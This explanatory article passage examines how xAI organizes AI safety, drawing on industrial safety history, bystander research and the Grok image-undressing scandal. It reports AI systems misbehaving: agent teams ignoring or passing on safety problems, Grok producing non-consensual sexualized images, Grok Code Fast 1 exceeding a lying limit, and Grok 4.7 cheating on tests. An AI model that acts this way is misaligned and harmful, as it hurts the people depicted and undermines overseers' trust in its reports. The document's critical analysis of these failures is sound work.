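A separate department can also encourage engineers to think that safety is somebody else's problem, even though they usually understand the hazards of their own work best. Toyota let any assembly-line worker stop production after noticing a defect. When Paul O'Neill took over the aluminum company Alcoa in 1987, he made worker safety every manager's first responsibility. By 2000, the rate of injuries that made Alcoa's workers miss a day of work had fallen by about 90%.

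But Toyota and Alcoa kept their specialists, and both gave ordinary workers a definite power or duty. A Toyota worker knows which cord to pull and that a supervisor will come. At Alcoa, O'Neill wanted to hear about every serious injury within a day. Musk hasn't described anything comparable at xAI, and hasn't said which employees can delay a release or what happens if they do.

Investigators of the next shuttle disaster, the breakup of Columbia in 2003, also drew the opposite lesson from Musk's. They found that NASA's safety staff couldn't effectively challenge the shuttle program because they depended on it for money. Musk is right that a powerless safety team is of little use, but the investigators recommended creating an independent engineering authority with its own budget and the final word on technical requirements. One of their models was the submarine safety program that the US Navy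 set up after losing Thresher in 1963. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under that program.

### When nobody in particular is responsible

One danger of sharing a duty is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when other people could act instead. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then played the sounds of one of them having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

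These figures show why adding people may not add safety. If five people each act with a probability of 31%, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%

That is no better than a single person who knows that nobody else will act. If one of the five had clear responsibility and behaved like the person who was alone, the chance would rise to

1 − 0.15 × 0.69⁴ = 97%

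The calculation supports Mowshowitz's view that shared responsibility works best with somebody in charge of it, although a company is different from a room full of strangers, and reviewing a model takes longer than calling for help. People are also more likely to step in when the danger is obvious, such as a rocket on fire, than when it is a subtle fault in a chatbot.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found a similar pattern among AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. Teams of agents could behave less safely than a single agent, largely because responsibility was diffused. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but letting agents talk in a group chat or criticize one another's work did not reliably help.

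Srinivasan and colleagues studied AI agents, which have no careers to protect and no friends at work, so the result can't settle how xAI should organize its staff. It bears more directly on xAI's products. Grok 4.7 can split a job among several agents that check one another's output, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Srinivasan and colleagues found similar checking unreliable for safety, though it may still catch ordinary mistakes.

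### Urgency, love and hate

In Collison's transcript, Musk says he gets so much out of his engineers because of a "maniacal sense of urgency" that spreads from him through the company. If people get things done, he says, "I love them, and if they don't, I hate them." He also says that he looks for trustworthiness and goodness of heart when hiring, and that he once gave too little weight to goodness of heart.

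Mowshowitz accepts that this approach gets results, because it gives the boss a lot of leverage and keeps everyone moving. But he wouldn't want to work for such a person or be friends with one, and thinks nobody should trust one. He warns that people who behave this way "poison" their own sources of information. An engineer who says a model needs another month of safety testing is reporting a delay, and Musk has just said he thinks poorly of people who don't deliver. One of Field's sources described the result this way: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

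This helps explain why Mowshowitz thinks the same habits, including deadlines that staff will miss half the time, are so dangerous when applied to AI. SpaceX can blow up an uncrewed rocket, find the fault and build another, as it did with several early Starships. But xAI might not get a second attempt if Musk is right that people couldn't control an AI far smarter than themselves.

Musk's way of dividing his time adds to the problem. He said he concentrates on the "limiting factor", whatever is holding a company back most, and spends little time with teams that are doing well. This works for rockets, because an explosion stops launches and a safety fault quickly becomes the limiting factor. But a chatbot can harm people while its business grows. Only the safeguards then hold the company back, so an executive looking for obstacles to remove is likely to notice them.

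The part of Musk's method that Mowshowitz likes could make AI safer. Musk holds technical reviews without advance preparation every week, and twice a week for urgent projects such as Tesla's next AI chip, so he doesn't have to rely on what managers tell him. Such a review might have prevented the Challenger disaster. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather could cause a leak, but their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the warning.

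Mowshowitz doubts that the rule against preparation can last. As far as he can tell, people avoid rehearsing only because they might stand out, so the rule would fail if most of them started. Musk partly addresses this by remembering what each person said the week before and checking whether the project is getting closer to a solution. But he is tracking progress towards a finished product, and the reviews would reveal safety problems only if he asked about them and engineers felt safe answering.

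### The undressing scandal

xAI had already shown how it handled a safety problem, a few weeks before Musk's reply. In December 2025 it built Grok's image editor into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photo by tagging Grok beneath it. By the end of the month, users were asking it to put women into bikinis or sexual poses without their consent, and Grok was posting the results publicly.

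The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December, about three every second. Around 23,000 appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because the Center extrapolated from a sample and judged ages by eye, and not every sexualized image of a child meets the legal definition. Gold reports that another group, AI Forensics, examined 20,000 of Grok's images. It found that 53% of those showing people showed them in minimal clothing, such as underwear, and that 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger.

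xAI could have prevented much of this. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan a picture for children and make its AI behave more cautiously if it finds any. The drawbacks are slower responses, more computing and some refusals of harmless requests. X's existing filters mostly looked for copies of known illegal images, so they were of little use against new ones.

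According to Siddiqui and colleagues, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, and found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. That difficulty is a problem with having no clear owner for safety. But the episode also gives Musk's argument some support, since X had safety teams and they couldn't prevent the scandal. Somebody needed the authority to delay the feature. Musk had that authority, but he was pressing for fewer restrictions.

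At first Musk joined in, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. On 3 January he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He later said he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok would obey each country's laws. xAI limited image generation to paying users, and X said it would block sexualized edits of real people where such edits are illegal. The Washington Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app.

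The scandal didn't hurt Grok's popularity. Daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same days of December, and the app climbed into Apple's top ten. Some of the new users may have come for other features, but a company that judges itself by growth had little commercial reason to regret the feature.

Regulators in Britain, California, the European Union and Malaysia opened investigations, and India ordered X to review Grok. In December 2026, Vergnolle still described the European case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week.

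### xAI's framework and its grades

xAI does have written safety rules. It had released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. A model card and a Risk Management Framework followed in August. The framework promises to make particular employees the "owners" of particular risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is a sensible answer to diffusion of responsibility, and it fits badly with Musk's claim that safety at xAI is simply everyone's job.

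The limits it sets are loose. Besides setting the 50% limit on lying, it lets xAI release a model that answers fewer than one in 20 requests for dangerous information. If a user made 20 different requests, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request often refuses the next, but a patient attacker would still have a good chance of getting an answer.

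xAI soon broke its limit on lying with Grok Code Fast 1. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, covered this as California was passing SB 53, a law that requires the largest AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Since January 2026, a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for SpaceX, but the law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

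Outside groups had rated xAI's safety practices poorly even before the departures. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015, gave xAI a D for safety, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. Meta and several Chinese companies did no better than xAI. Earlier that year the French nonprofit SaferAI had scored xAI's risk management at 18%, against 35% for Anthropic, the highest score. Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may miss good work done privately. A dedicated safety team also doesn't guarantee a good grade, since no company got better than a C+ from the institute.

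### What xAI changed

Siddiqui and colleagues report that after the image scandal xAI advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build systems that detect abuse and child exploitation. xAI also sought a full-time manager of safety operations in Bastrop, Texas. The posting, *Manager, Safety Operations*, which has since closed, includes a warning to applicants about violent threats and pornography, which suggests that the job is about moderating content. That work matters, but xAI wouldn't learn from it whether a future Grok would resist shutdown or deceive its makers. Still, the advertisements show that xAI was creating dedicated safety jobs, despite what Musk said about departments.

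The company's latest models have stronger safeguards. Deutscher reports the company's claim that Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of how well a model blocks requests for help with malicious biology and hacking. But a model can do well on such tests and still misbehave on its own initiative, as Grok 4.7 did when it cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

Meanwhile the company kept losing people. In March Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*). Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left the Grok team since SpaceX bought xAI. New staff can learn a company's safety procedures only if someone who knows them stays.

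Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made his complaints under his own name. He joined the company in 2024, rose to a leadership position, and sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, shortly after becoming president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to Claims Journal, he says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to its leaders on AI safety. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he repeated his concerns about Grok at a New York City Council hearing in October. Kim is seeking damages, so he has an interest in the outcome. The companies didn't immediately respond to the suit.

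Kim's account is kinder to Musk than Mowshowitz's. Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, Kim's supervisor, refused to allow it and then fired him. Ba was also the cofounder who led xAI's safety work. If Kim is right, the person responsible for safety could fire an employee for insisting on it, and Musk's expectation that his staff would test Grok properly wasn't enough to prevent that.
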